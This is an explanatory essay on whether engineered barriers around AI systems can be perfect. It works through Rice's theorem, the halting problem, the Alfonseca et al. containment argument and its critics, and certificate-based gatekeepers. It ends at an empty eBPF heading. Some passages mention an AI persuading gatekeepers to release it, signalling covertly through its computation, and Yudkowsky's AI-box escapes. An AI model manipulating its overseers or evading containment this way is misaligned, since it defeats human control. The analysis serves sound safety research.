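# Can engineering make a barrier around an AI system perfect? Rice's theorem and the limits of verifying programs

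## What is a barrier around an AI system, and what does Rice's theorem say?

A barrier around an AI system is any hardware, software or procedure meant to stop the system from having certain effects outside a set boundary. Containment means keeping the system's effects inside that boundary while it runs. Engineers built barriers around untrusted programs, such as viruses, long before anyone worried about advanced AI, and most proposals for containing AI borrow tools from that earlier work.

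Some writers argue that however many holes an engineer closes in a barrier, others will stay open, and that mathematics guarantees this. They often cite Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953. Roughly, it states that no algorithm can decide how arbitrary programs behave. The theorem is true, but what it implies for barriers depends on its exact wording and on what someone means by a perfect barrier.

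### What barriers consist of

A small company might use an AI assistant to keep its books. The assistant writes short programs and runs them. It may change the files in a folder of invoices, but it must never change a file named "payroll". The company gives the assistant a computer of its own. The operating system runs the assistant's programs in a sandbox, where they can open only the files on a list. A network filter drops every connection except the one to the company's bank. A monitor records each command and halts everything if a command touches payroll. An accountant approves each payment by hand. Each of these five measures is a barrier, and so is the whole arrangement.

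Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, survey such mechanisms for a harder case: testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a person across most tasks, whose motives the testers don't know. Their survey includes the air gap, which cuts a computer off from every network, and the virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. They also want "tripwires", checks that stop the system when it enters areas it shouldn't, and logs that the system cannot alter. They judge no single mechanism sufficient, because researchers were still finding flaws in the leading sandboxes and virtual machines when they wrote, and a clever enough system might persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. They therefore propose layers, so that an attacker has to break the inner one before it can probe the next. They expect layering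 to help considerably in practice, though that falls well short of a perfect barrier.

### Three things "perfect" can mean

In the plainest sense, a barrier is perfect, or airtight, if nothing forbidden ever crosses it. Airtightness is easy to achieve if the system doesn't need to be useful, since a computer that nobody switches on will never change the payroll file. Babcock and colleagues discuss a less drastic measure, which is to let an AI system answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They think this would work against a system that tries to persuade people to let it out, but would also severely reduce the system's usefulness.

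An exact barrier is airtight and also lets through everything permitted. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) build this stronger requirement into their definitions in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and allows it to act otherwise. An airtight barrier that blocks even one harmless action fails this definition.

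A barrier is proven if somebody can show that it is airtight, or exact. The company's sandbox might have no flaws even if the company has no way to know that. A proof also concerns a mathematical model of the barrier, which can leave things out. For example, an air-gapped computer in a model has no way to send a message, but a physical one gives off radio waves, and Babcock and colleagues point out that an AI system could signal to an outside observer by adjusting details of its computation.

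These claims are easy to confuse. Even if nobody can build an exact barrier or prove that a barrier is airtight, it doesn't follow that every barrier leaks.

### The halting problem

One way to enforce the payroll rule would be to have a second program check each program before the assistant runs it. The checker would read the program's text and output "yes" if the program would ever write to payroll and "no" if it would not. Nobody can build a checker that is right about every program. The reason is easiest to see in a simpler case, the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop.

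Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. The halting problem is the standard example. Its proof relies on the fact that a program's text is data like any other, so that one program can take another as its input, or even take itself. (A program that counts words can count the words in its own source code.) The usual argument, as Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, present it, goes like this:

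1. Suppose some program H always finishes and correctly outputs whether program p halts on input x, for every p and x.
2. Build a program q that takes a program p as input and runs H on the pair (p, p). If H outputs "halts", q goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "does not halt", q stops at once.
3. Run q on its own text. If q halts on q, then H outputs "halts", so q loops. If q does not halt on q, then H outputs "does not halt", so q stops.

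Both cases contradict themselves, so H cannot exist.

The argument also shows how to take any proposed halting tester, however sophisticated, and build a program that it gets wrong. The textbook *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* applies this method to a crude tester that searches a program's text for the words "while" and "for" and, if it finds either, outputs that the program never halts. The resulting program contains a "while" loop but enters it only if the tester outputs "halts" for that same program. The tester finds the word "while" and outputs "never halts", so the program skips the loop and stops.

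Alan Turing usually gets the credit for this result, but Turing (1936), *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, proved something slightly different. His machines are meant to print the digits of a number for ever, and he called a machine "circle-free" if it does so. He showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it is circle-free. In the proof, an imaginary machine works through a numbered list of all machines until it reaches its own number, where it can find the digit it needs only by having already found it. Hamkins and Nenu observe that the word "halt" does not occur in Turing's paper. They trace the familiar argument to a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene and the name "halting problem" to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Strachey (1965) gave a version a few lines long in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, explaining that Turing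 had once given him a proof but he had forgotten the details.

A second theorem in Turing's paper is more relevant to barriers. It states that no machine can determine, for an arbitrary machine M, whether M ever prints a given symbol, say 0. If some machine R could, we could use it to build a machine G. G would apply R first to M, then to a copy of M that prints some other mark in place of its first 0, then to a copy that does so for its first two 0s, and so on. G would print a 0 only when it found that one of these machines never prints a 0. It would therefore print a 0 exactly when M prints finitely many 0s, so applying R to G would determine whether M prints infinitely many. Repeating the procedure for the symbol 1 would then determine whether M is circle-free, which no machine can do.

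The company's question is the same, with "writes to payroll" in place of "prints 0". Given any program p and input x, we can write a new program that runs p on x with p's own file commands switched off, then writes to payroll. The new program writes to payroll exactly when p halts on x, so a perfect predictor of writes would solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this construction to a plan to solve a puzzle and then open a safe, which is harmless exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

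### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that halting and printing share their undecidability with nearly every question about what a program computes. In modern terms, if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program does. More exactly, if two programs compute the same function (the same output for every input, and no output for the same inputs), then both have the property or both lack it. The textbook's example is a pair of programs that double a whole number, one by multiplying by two and the other by adding two repeatedly in a loop. "The output is never smaller than the input" is a semantic property, so it must be true of both programs if it is true of one.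 "The text contains a loop" is true only of the second program, so it is a syntactic property, which depends on how the program is written.

Both conditions in the theorem are necessary. Without "semantic" it would be false, because some programs have fewer than 100 lines and others don't, and a checker can tell which by counting. Line count isn't semantic, since adding blank lines to a program changes its length but not its behaviour. The other condition, that some programs have the property and others lack it, excludes properties for which the answer never varies, such as "computes something that some program computes". Writers on AI sometimes omit the semantic condition. Alfonseca and colleagues paraphrase the theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which taken literally would make it impossible for a checker to count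 lines.

The definition above mentions only outputs, so Rice's theorem applies to "ever writes to this file" if writes to the file count as part of a program's output. Turing's printing theorem leads to the same conclusion without that assumption, and Pérez-Acle proves a version of Rice's theorem for any rule that depends only on what an observer can see a program do. Rice's theorem doesn't cover speed, because a fast program and a slow one may compute the same function. For example, "stops within a thousand steps on input 0" is decidable, because we can run the program for a thousand steps and check whether it has stopped.

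The proof takes a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, and turns any decider for it into a decider for halting. We can assume that the program that loops for ever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, we can use the opposite property instead, since deciding one decides the other.) Let Y be a program that has the property. To decide whether a program N halts on input 0, we write a new program that, on input x, first runs N on 0, discards the result, and then does whatever Y does on x.

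If N halts on 0, the new program gets past its first instruction and computes the same function as Y, so it has the property. If N never halts on 0, the new program never gets past its first instruction and computes the same function as the endless loop, so it lacks the property. A decider for the property could therefore determine whether N halts on 0 from the text of the new program, without anyone running it. Deciding whether a program halts on 0 is no easier than the general halting problem, because for any program p and input x one can write a program that ignores its own input and runs p on x. The halting problem is undecidable, so the decider cannot exist.

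Rice's own proof deals with sets of whole numbers and the programs that list their members. It considers a property that at least one of these sets has and at least one lacks. Rice showed that if a procedure can list all the programs whose sets have the property, then the set of all whole numbers must have it. If the property were decidable, procedures could list both the programs whose sets have it and the programs whose sets lack it. The set of all whole numbers would then both have the property and lack it, which is impossible, so the property is not decidable.

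Rice showed that his theorem still holds if we admit only programs that finish on every input. It holds even for the primitive recursive functions, which a programmer can write using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they begin. Every run of such a program ends, but Rice's questions are about everything the program will ever list, so they still cover infinitely many inputs.

### Sound and complete checkers

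Suppose the company has a checker that reads each program before it runs and either passes or rejects it. A program is unsafe here if it would ever write to payroll. A checker is sound if it never passes an unsafe program, and complete if it passes every safe one.

This example uses four programs. Date prints today's date. Raise writes a new salary into payroll. Dead Branch contains a command to write to payroll that runs only if 2 + 2 = 5. Splice joins "pay" to "roll" and writes to the file with that name. The example also assumes that programs can change files only with the write command.

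| Program | Safe? | Pass everything | Reject any text containing "payroll" | Reject any text containing a write command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | yes | pass | pass | pass |
| Raise | no | pass | reject | reject |
| Dead Branch | yes | pass | reject | reject |
| Splice | no | pass | pass | reject |

A barrier that passes every program is complete but not sound. The search for the word "payroll" is neither, since it lets Splice through and stops Dead Branch, which is harmless. The ban on write commands is sound, and not only for these four programs. It isn't complete, because it rejects Dead Branch and would also reject every program that updates an invoice, which is the assistant's job.

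A sound and complete checker for these four programs is easy to build, because it can store the four answers. No checker for all possible programs can be sound, complete and certain to finish, because it would decide whether an arbitrary program ever writes to payroll, which Turing's theorem shows is impossible. A checker for all programs must therefore approve some unsafe programs, reject some safe ones, or run for ever on some programs.

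Rice's theorem concerns predicting a program's behavior from its text. The sandbox on the company's computer works without such predictions, by blocking an attempt to open payroll when it happens.

### One method for all programs

Right after stating his theorem in plain words, Rice added: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The theorem implies that no single method works for every program, but it doesn't imply that any particular program's behaviour is unknowable. For example, a program without loops or anything equivalent always halts, and programmers regularly establish that far more complicated programs halt too.

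Nobody has been able to settle some concrete cases, although some people believe a careful enough person could settle any of them. The textbook gives an example only a few lines long. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Whether it ever stops depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. If a command to write to payroll is added at the end, nobody knows whether the resulting program is safe.

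The word "undecidable" does not apply to single programs, even the Goldbach program. If one algorithm outputs "safe" for every input and another always outputs "unsafe", one of them is correct about the Goldbach program. Mathematicians don't yet know which, but a proof of the conjecture would settle the question.

Every method provably fails on some program, but it does not follow that any single program defeats every method. Pérez-Acle considers rulebooks that admit a program only on finite evidence a machine can check, and shows that every sound rulebook n bits long omits some compliant program of roughly n bits. A different sound rulebook may well admit that program, but it will omit another compliant one. An engineer with one program to certify can therefore look for a method that suits it, whereas a gatekeeper who must rule on whatever an AI system submits may meet programs chosen because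 the gatekeeper's method fails on them.

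## Does undecidability prove that a general AI cannot be contained?

The best-known attempt to draw a conclusion about AI from undecidability is a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. They consider a gatekeeper that has to judge whether a program running a superintelligence will harm humans. They describe a superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's words, as smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field". They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits inherent to computing. Their theorem is correct, and most of the dispute is about what they count as containment and which programs a superintelligence would have to run.

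### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They assume that somebody has already defined harm precisely enough to program it. The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose a function Harm(R, D) always finishes, and correctly returns TRUE if running R on D harms humans and FALSE if it doesn't.
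2. Build a barrier, Control(R, D), which calls Harm. It disables the run if Harm returns TRUE and allows it if Harm returns FALSE.
3. Write a program HaltHarm(T, I), which runs a Turing machine T on an input I. If that run ever ends, HaltHarm calls HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms humans and takes a finite time.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm with the input (T, I). Running T harms nobody, so HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

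This is their Theorem 1, that the harming problem is undecidable. The construction is the same as the one for the payroll file, except that the outcome is more harmful. Replacing Harm with another method wouldn't make Control work either. If any method always made the right choice before the run, we could work out what Harm would have returned from whether Control allowed the run. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes a similar point about whether an arbitrary AI model pursues the objective its designers intended.

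Theorem 1 is about arbitrary programs, so Alfonseca and colleagues need extra assumptions to apply it to a superintelligence, R. They assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any Turing machine from a description of it, and that R's programming language includes HarmHumans(). From this they derive Corollary 3, that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

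The last step of the proof assumes that running T harms nobody because a Turing machine, in the paper's words, "is isolated from the external world". Without that assumption, T might hurt somebody before it halted, or without ever halting, and we could no longer use HaltHarm to determine whether T halts. The payroll construction switched off the inner program's file commands for the same reason. The proof that containment is incomputable therefore relies on a perfectly isolated machine. This isn't a contradiction, because the isolation belongs to a mathematical model and HaltHarm as a whole is not isolated, but it does suggest that the theorem isn't about whether isolation works.

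### Why a locked room is no counterexample

Suppose the company puts its bookkeeping assistant in a steel room with no network connection, and nobody ever reads or uses anything it computes. If we model the walls as perfect, nothing harmful gets out, whatever programs the assistant runs. This seems to contradict the paper's title, but it doesn't contradict the corollary, because Alfonseca and colleagues define "containable" as requiring an exact barrier, and the steel room also blocks harmless actions.

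The paper mentions complete isolation in a Faraday cage (an enclosure that blocks radio signals). It treats this as an extreme outcome because it would forgo the enormous benefits of a superintelligence, and it doesn't claim that the cage would leak. The paper proves that no algorithm can serve as an exact barrier for all programs, but this doesn't settle whether an airtight barrier is possible.

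Their introduction to the theorem fits this reading. They ask the reader to imagine a best case, in which a superintelligence is already in perfect containment and experts test it there to decide whether to let it out. They then prove that the experts' question is undecidable.

In the model, the steel room guarantees that an AI will never act harmfully under any conditions, so the theorem doesn't rule out containment. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, reads the theorem as suggesting that no containment strategy can guarantee this. The difficulty is a trade-off between safety and usefulness, and the theorem doesn't establish how bad that trade-off has to be.

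Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, in the best case, people will have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But undecidability doesn't rule out a sound checker, which errs only by rejecting harmless programs. They also write that any solution to the harming problem would have to simulate the program R in isolation and predict the consequences. An exact solution might have to do so, but the company's ban on write commands keeps payroll safe without simulating anything.

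Control also has to decide before R runs. A monitor could instead let HaltHarm run and block the call to HarmHumans() if it came, without anyone knowing whether T halts. Blocking the call is easy in this example because the harmful step is labeled, which real harms generally aren't.

### Does a superintelligence have to run arbitrary programs?

Many press summaries presented the paper as refuting the possibility of safe advanced AI. In February 2021, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. CSER accepts that no procedure can check every program for safety, but objects that engineers don't need one. They need to reason about the particular programs they build, and they do this every day. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet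 Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Researchers in formal verification, who write machine-checked proofs that a model of a system meets its specification, have shown that an operating system correctly implements its design.

Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to rule out this reply with their assumption about universal Turing machines. If a superintelligence may run any program as part of its work, then showing that it is safe seems to require showing that every program is safe. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, and that doesn't lead anyone to call people unpredictable in principle.

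There is a further gap in the assumption, which CSER doesn't discuss. Being able to simulate any program does not make a machine's harmful actions undecidable. Suppose the company has two assistants, both of which run any program that a customer sends in:

- The first gives the customer's program full access to the company's files. Whether it ever writes to payroll depends on what the customer sent, so no algorithm can predict this for every submission.
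- The second runs the program in an interpreter that has no file commands, and prints the result on a screen. It never writes to payroll, and we can see this without knowing anything about the customer's program.

With unlimited memory, both assistants could simulate a universal Turing machine, but the first is unpredictable because a forbidden action can depend on the outcome of an arbitrary computation. The assumption that R's language contains HarmHumans() doesn't establish this dependence, because a program needn't use every command in its language.

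The second assistant is less reassuring about harm in general than about payroll, because the accountant reads the screen, and a message on it could persuade the accountant to do something harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues stress that R processes data about complex interactions with humans, and this is probably the best reason to think their missing link would exist in practice.

They also argue that restricting the machine would defeat its purpose. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. A superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation, have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. They think this "seems unavoidable" if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

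So Alfonseca and colleagues need the premise that a system can be useful enough for problems like epidemics and poverty only if its actions depend on computations too general for anyone to verify. That premise depends on what solving those problems requires as well as on computer science, and they don't prove it. A program that designs vaccines might search an enormous number of possible molecules and still be unable to do anything except print a list of them.

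CSER's argument depends on people being able to build a very capable AI to a design they can reason about. Its examples are an operating system and a program that prints "I am not dangerous", neither of which resembles a general AI. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that machine learning makes assumptions about a system's eventual behaviour harder to justify, and CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences, which it calls a great potential source of risk. CSER also expects that the routines a superintelligence chose to run would be ones "likely to end", which may well be true but isn't guaranteed. A rule against running arbitrary subroutines would also be awkward for the company, because its assistant works by writing and running new programs.

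Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of judging harm with another undecidable problem. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols of all the n-state machines that halt when started on a blank tape. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. They explain that people can still settle the question for a given n, but the algorithm required becomes more complex without limit as n grows. They think it reasonable to assume that judging harm is harder still. If so, a team assessing one enormous AI system should expect the work to be very hard, but the theorem doesn't imply that the team must fail.

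### The same argument applied to a calculator

CSER also remarks that an argument like this one seems to show that all programs are unpredictable. That conclusion is false, because we can predict what a calculator will do.

For any Turing machine T, we can write a program that takes two whole numbers, a and b, and runs T for a + b steps. If T is still running after those steps, the program outputs a + b. If T has halted, it outputs 0. This program always finishes, and it adds every pair of numbers correctly exactly when T never halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any given program adds would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So "adds two numbers" is undecidable, just as "harms humans" is, but people have still built calculators that add.

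They managed it because an engineer making a calculator picks one method of adding and shows that it works, instead of collecting arbitrary programs and testing each one for addition. The engineer would reject a strange program like the one above even if T ran for ever, but little would be lost by rejecting it.

I think this objection defeats any argument of the form "safety is undecidable, so nobody can build a safe AI".

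The addition example gives no reason to expect that safety is as easy to verify. Nobody has a definition of harm that is as widely agreed on as the definition of a correct sum. The engineer also chose the method for adding, whereas training a large AI model produces a program that no person wrote. The model still isn't an arbitrary program, because it has a known structure that an inspector can use, but the undecidability results don't settle how much that helps.

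### Fox on what a machine does and how it does it

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024), a physicist at the University of Colorado, argues that Alfonseca and colleagues misapply Rice's theorem. He calls any set of Turing machines a "trait", which is "semantic" if it depends only on the machines' outputs and "syntactic" otherwise. Rice's theorem doesn't cover syntactic traits, so it applies to containment only if containment is semantic. Fox agrees that containment is semantic, and therefore undecidable, under the definition he attributes to Alfonseca and colleagues, which counts a machine as contained if its outputs never harm humans.

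Fox prefers a stricter definition of containment. A contained machine must never reveal classified information, meaning information that could harm people if it got out, either in its output or while it works. He imagines a machine that writes a secret on its tape, erases it, and then computes what some harmless machine computes. The two machines have the same outputs, but anyone watching the first machine's tape could read the secret. Containment in this sense is syntactic, so Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether it is decidable. He thinks the same is true of intelligence, because a chatbot that took a year to answer each question might not strike us as intelligent, and speed isn't a semantic property.

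Fox acknowledges that a syntactic trait can still be undecidable. For example, Turing's printing theorem shows that no algorithm can decide whether a machine ever writes a certain symbol on its tape, a trait that depends on how the machine works as well as on what it outputs. Fox also proves that a trait is undecidable if it meets a condition on what he calls its semantic part. A machine with the trait belongs to the semantic part if every machine computing the same function also has the trait. The condition is that the semantic part isn't empty and that the trait contains at least one other machine, but only finitely many. A decider for such a trait could be turned into a decider for its semantic part by listing the other machines and excluding them, but Rice's theorem rules out a decider for the semantic part. Fox doesn't show that containment meets this condition, so he regards its decidability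 as open.

His criticism holds for the passages where Alfonseca and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, including their claim that nobody can decide whether a machine is superintelligent. It doesn't apply to Theorem 1, whose proof uses the halting problem directly. The same proof also seems to work for Fox's own definition. A program could run T on I and then output a secret. If running T reveals nothing secret, the program is contained exactly when T never halts on I, so no algorithm can recognise all contained machines.

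Fox himself suspects that containment is undecidable. He cites experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text chat and talked his way out in three cases out of five. These experiments are evidence that people are unreliable barriers, but they have no bearing on undecidability, which concerns whether an algorithm can classify infinitely many machines.

### From undecidability to uncontrollability

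Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the general problem of controlling AI has no solution and that people can hope for "Safer AI" but never for completely safe AI. He doesn't think that is good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. Part of his argument is that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it, but he knows of no proof or rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable. This is a reasonable complaint, but the lack of such a proof doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable.

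Yampolskiy deliberately studies the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He reasons correctly that anyone who could control such a system could also control easier ones, but a proof that no one can control it would not show that easier systems are uncontrollable too. He accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe and never changes. All AI systems built so far fall between that program and his worst case, and he leaves the analysis of easier and average cases to future work.

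One of his arguments, which Haider summarises, uses the order "Disobey this order". An AI that obeys this order disobeys it, and vice versa. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, compares the proof's structure to Gödel's and limits the proof to "degenerate conditions" and to explicit control, in which the AI carries out direct commands. The paradox does show that nothing can obey every order someone could phrase. But a barrier doesn't rely on the AI's obedience, and the walls of the steel room work the same way whatever orders the assistant receives.

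In the most recent claim of this kind, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), including Hector Zenil of King's College London, say they have proved that perfect alignment of AI agents with human values is mathematically impossible. Their paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, appeared in *PNAS Nexus*, and the proof is in a separate document, *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*. The proof concerns whether an agent's outputs eventually settle into a stable pattern. It uses an agent that simulates a Turing machine M on an input x, and whose outputs become constant if M halts and keep changing if it doesn't. Anyone who could always predict whether such agents stabilise could solve the halting problem.

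Up to this point the argument is sound, and it closely resembles HaltHarm. The paper then extends the conclusion to "any LLM AI agent" (any agent built on a large language model). If this means that no single method works for all such agents, it needs the further premise that these agents can carry out arbitrary computations. If it means that each agent is unpredictable, it is false, because an agent that answers "yes" to everything stabilises at once. The paper also claims that steering an AI's behaviour is impossible "for exactly the same reason", but steering doesn't always require prediction. The company can cut the power to its assistant at six o'clock every evening without knowing what the assistant would have done at seven.

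They also appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproven. In their view, a sufficiently general AI will encounter such statements and have to use heuristics or outside data, which makes its behaviour unpredictable. Any system supervising it would also be incomplete, they argue, so no finite hierarchy of control could ensure full predictability. An earlier preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), states more bluntly that a universal system's behaviour "cannot be fully predicted or controlled from an external vantage point".

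This confuses what a system can prove with what it will do. A program that searches for a proof for one hour and then prints "don't know" behaves predictably when given an unprovable statement. Gödel's theorem also gives no reason to think that "this barrier holds" is unprovable for any particular barrier. The King's College London news item *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* goes further and reports that a sufficiently powerful AI "will inevitably explore behaviours we didn't predict or plan for". Perhaps it will, but undecidability limits what a general method can predict, and it doesn't imply that any given system will do something surprising.

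Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard misalignment as inevitable and propose to manage it by running many AI agents with different goals, so that no single agent dominates. They argue that the probability of all the agents turning harmful falls exponentially with their number, assuming that their objectives are "orthogonal". The argument relies heavily on that assumption, because agents that share a weakness could all fail together. They also ran ten ethical debates in two settings. In one, a human tried to unsettle proprietary models such as ChatGPT. In the other, two openly available models took that role in debates with other open models. Across 1,029 comments, the open models changed their opinions more often than the proprietary ones and took a wider range of positions.

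The debates give some evidence of how easily these models change their stated opinions, but they don't test the impossibility claim. They do contain a small example of control without prediction, because the experimenters ended every debate after 50 comments or 45 minutes at the latest, whether or not the models' opinions would ever have settled.

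## What can a checker guarantee by reading a program before it runs?

No checker can be sound, complete and certain to finish for all programs, but the company could settle for a gatekeeper that reads each program the assistant writes and lets it run only if there is evidence that it will leave payroll alone. In a single-author preprint from November 2026, Pérez-Acle works out what such a gatekeeper can achieve.

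This gatekeeper may study a program's code and run it for any length of time, but it must back every verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If a program writes to payroll at step 412, the certificate could be the number 412, which we check by running the program for 412 steps.

Certificates can be much harder to find than to check. A gatekeeper can try every possible certificate in turn and will find a valid one if it exists, but if none exists, the search never ends. Certificates can therefore be available for every program in a set, and for no others, only if the set is confirmable. This means that some procedure eventually outputs "yes" for every program in the set and never does so for any other program, though it may run for ever on those other programs.

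### Evidence that something will never happen

Pérez-Acle considers three rules, which we can translate into the company's terms:

- A program must never write to payroll. This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens, so any violation shows after finitely many steps.
- What a program publishes must not depend on a secret. If the assistant publishes a monthly report, the report must read the same whichever of two salaries the director earns.
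- A program must eventually answer every request. This is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens, which no finite record can refute.

We can confirm that a program violates the payroll rule by running it and waiting for the write, but no procedure can confirm compliance for every safe program. Suppose one could, eventually outputting "yes" for every safe program and never for an unsafe one. For any program p and input x, we can build the program used earlier, which runs p on x with p's file commands switched off and then writes to payroll. That program is safe exactly when p never halts on x, so the procedure would eventually output "yes" if p never halts. If p does halt, we can confirm that by running it on x. Alternating between steps of the procedure and steps of p would therefore always tell us whether p halts on x, which would solve the halting problem,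 and that is impossible.

Pérez-Acle tested a version of the program that looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and writes to payroll if it finds one. The tests ran for 10 to 1,000,000 steps, and the program passed all of them. The longest examined every even number up to 2,000,004. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the program would have passed a far longer test too. The tests did catch a similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, at step 1,001. But certifying that the Goldbach program is safe would amount to proving the conjecture.

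For the other two rules, neither compliance nor violation is confirmable. Consider a program that publishes a 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs p and publishes a 0 only if p halts. The program leaks the secret exactly when p never halts, so confirming the leak would mean confirming that p never halts. Someone who compares the two runs can't tell whether the second report is missing or late. Compliance can't be confirmed either, because a program that runs p and then publishes the secret keeps the secret exactly when p never halts.

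The rule about answering requests fails in a similar way. On request number n, one program could run p for n steps and answer only if p hasn't halted by then, so it answers every request exactly when p never halts. Another program could run p to the end before answering anything, so it breaks the rule exactly when p never halts.

### What a finite record can settle

If a program writes to payroll, a finite record of its behaviour shows this, and nothing the program does later can undo it. But no finite record can show that a program will never write to payroll, because the next step might be the write. Pérez-Acle proves that whether a rule about visible behaviour can be confirmed depends only on such records. A set of programs is confirmable exactly when a machine can generate a list of finite records such that a program belongs to the set if and only if the start of its behaviour matches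 one of them.

This gives a quick way to find a side of a rule, compliance or violation, that certificates can't cover. Some programs never do anything visible, and these silent programs either all obey the rule or all break it. If any other program is on the opposite side, the silent programs' side is not confirmable, because a program that has done nothing so far might still act. Silent programs obey the payroll rule, so compliance with it is not confirmable, but they break the rule about answering requests, so violations of that rule are not confirmable.

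Pérez-Acle recommends that anyone who wants a certifiable rule require something a program visibly does. "Notifies the accountant before its first write" can be confirmed, because once the notice has gone out with no write before it, nothing later can change that. But this advice has limited value for the company, because a program could notify the accountant and then write to payroll. The new rule is easier to certify partly because it requires less.

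### A safe program that every rulebook omits

Pérez-Acle calls a fixed method of checking certificates a rulebook, and shows how to construct a safe program, q, for which a given sound rulebook accepts no certificate. The program searches all possible certificates for one that the rulebook accepts as evidence that q is safe. If it finds one, it writes to payroll.

If the rulebook had a certificate for q, q would find it and write to payroll. The rulebook would then have certified an unsafe program, which contradicts our assumption that it is sound. So there is no such certificate, and q searches forever without writing to payroll. This means q is safe, but the rulebook doesn't certify it.

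A program can refer to its own text in this way because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that every general programming language has programs that can reconstruct their own code. Apart from this self-reference, q contains only a copy of the rulebook's checking procedure and a fixed wrapper. If the checking procedure is n bits long, q is n bits plus a constant. The constant can make up most of q when the rulebook is small. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple rulebooks of 64 to 409 characters, and the wrapper took up more than 900 characters each time. For a checker with thousands of lines of code, the constant would be a small fraction of q's length.

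Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can conclude from this argument that q is safe. They could add q to the rulebook, but the enlarged rulebook would omit another safe program, built from the new checking procedure. Every sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs, so adding finitely many can't make it complete. Random choices don't help either, because a gatekeeper that must never admit an unsafe program can't use them to admit any more safe programs.

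The preprint gives versions of q for the other rules, and one of them doesn't work as printed. It is supposed to answer each request if it finds no certificate, but its search never ends, so it never answers. An easy repair is to have it search only the first n certificates when it receives request number n. The payroll argument doesn't have this problem, because there q is meant to do nothing.

### A list that is good enough

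The company has no use for q, which only searches. It needs programs that update invoices. A gatekeeper that admitted all of those and nothing unsafe would be good enough, even if it rejected every other safe program.

Pérez-Acle's positive result says when this is possible. Let O be the set of programs that the gatekeeper must admit, and P the set of all safe programs. A gatekeeper that always finishes can admit everything in O and nothing unsafe exactly when there is a set A that contains all of O, lies entirely within P, and has a decidable membership test:

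O ⊆ A ⊆ P

If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, it's enough for A to be confirmable. Given such a set, the gatekeeper runs the membership test and admits every program that passes. Conversely, if a gatekeeper already works, the programs it admits form such a set.

For example, A could contain every program in which each write command gives the full name of an invoice file. A checker can recognise these programs by reading them. If programs can change files only with write commands, no program in A can change payroll. Unlike the earlier ban on all write commands, this rule lets the assistant do its job. The checker still rejects the harmless program whose command to write to payroll is in a branch that never runs, but the assistant can leave that command out.

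The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a list exists. If the company insisted on admitting every safe program, O would equal P, and no list would work. Crude lists can also leave out many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every machine of a very simple kind with three, four or five states, and measured what share of the safe ones pass the test "contains no forbidden operation anywhere". The share fell from 71.9% for three states to 47.3% for five.

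The theorem also makes clear that Alfonseca and colleagues disagree with CSER about whether a checkable list of safe programs can include the ones a useful superintelligence would need.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

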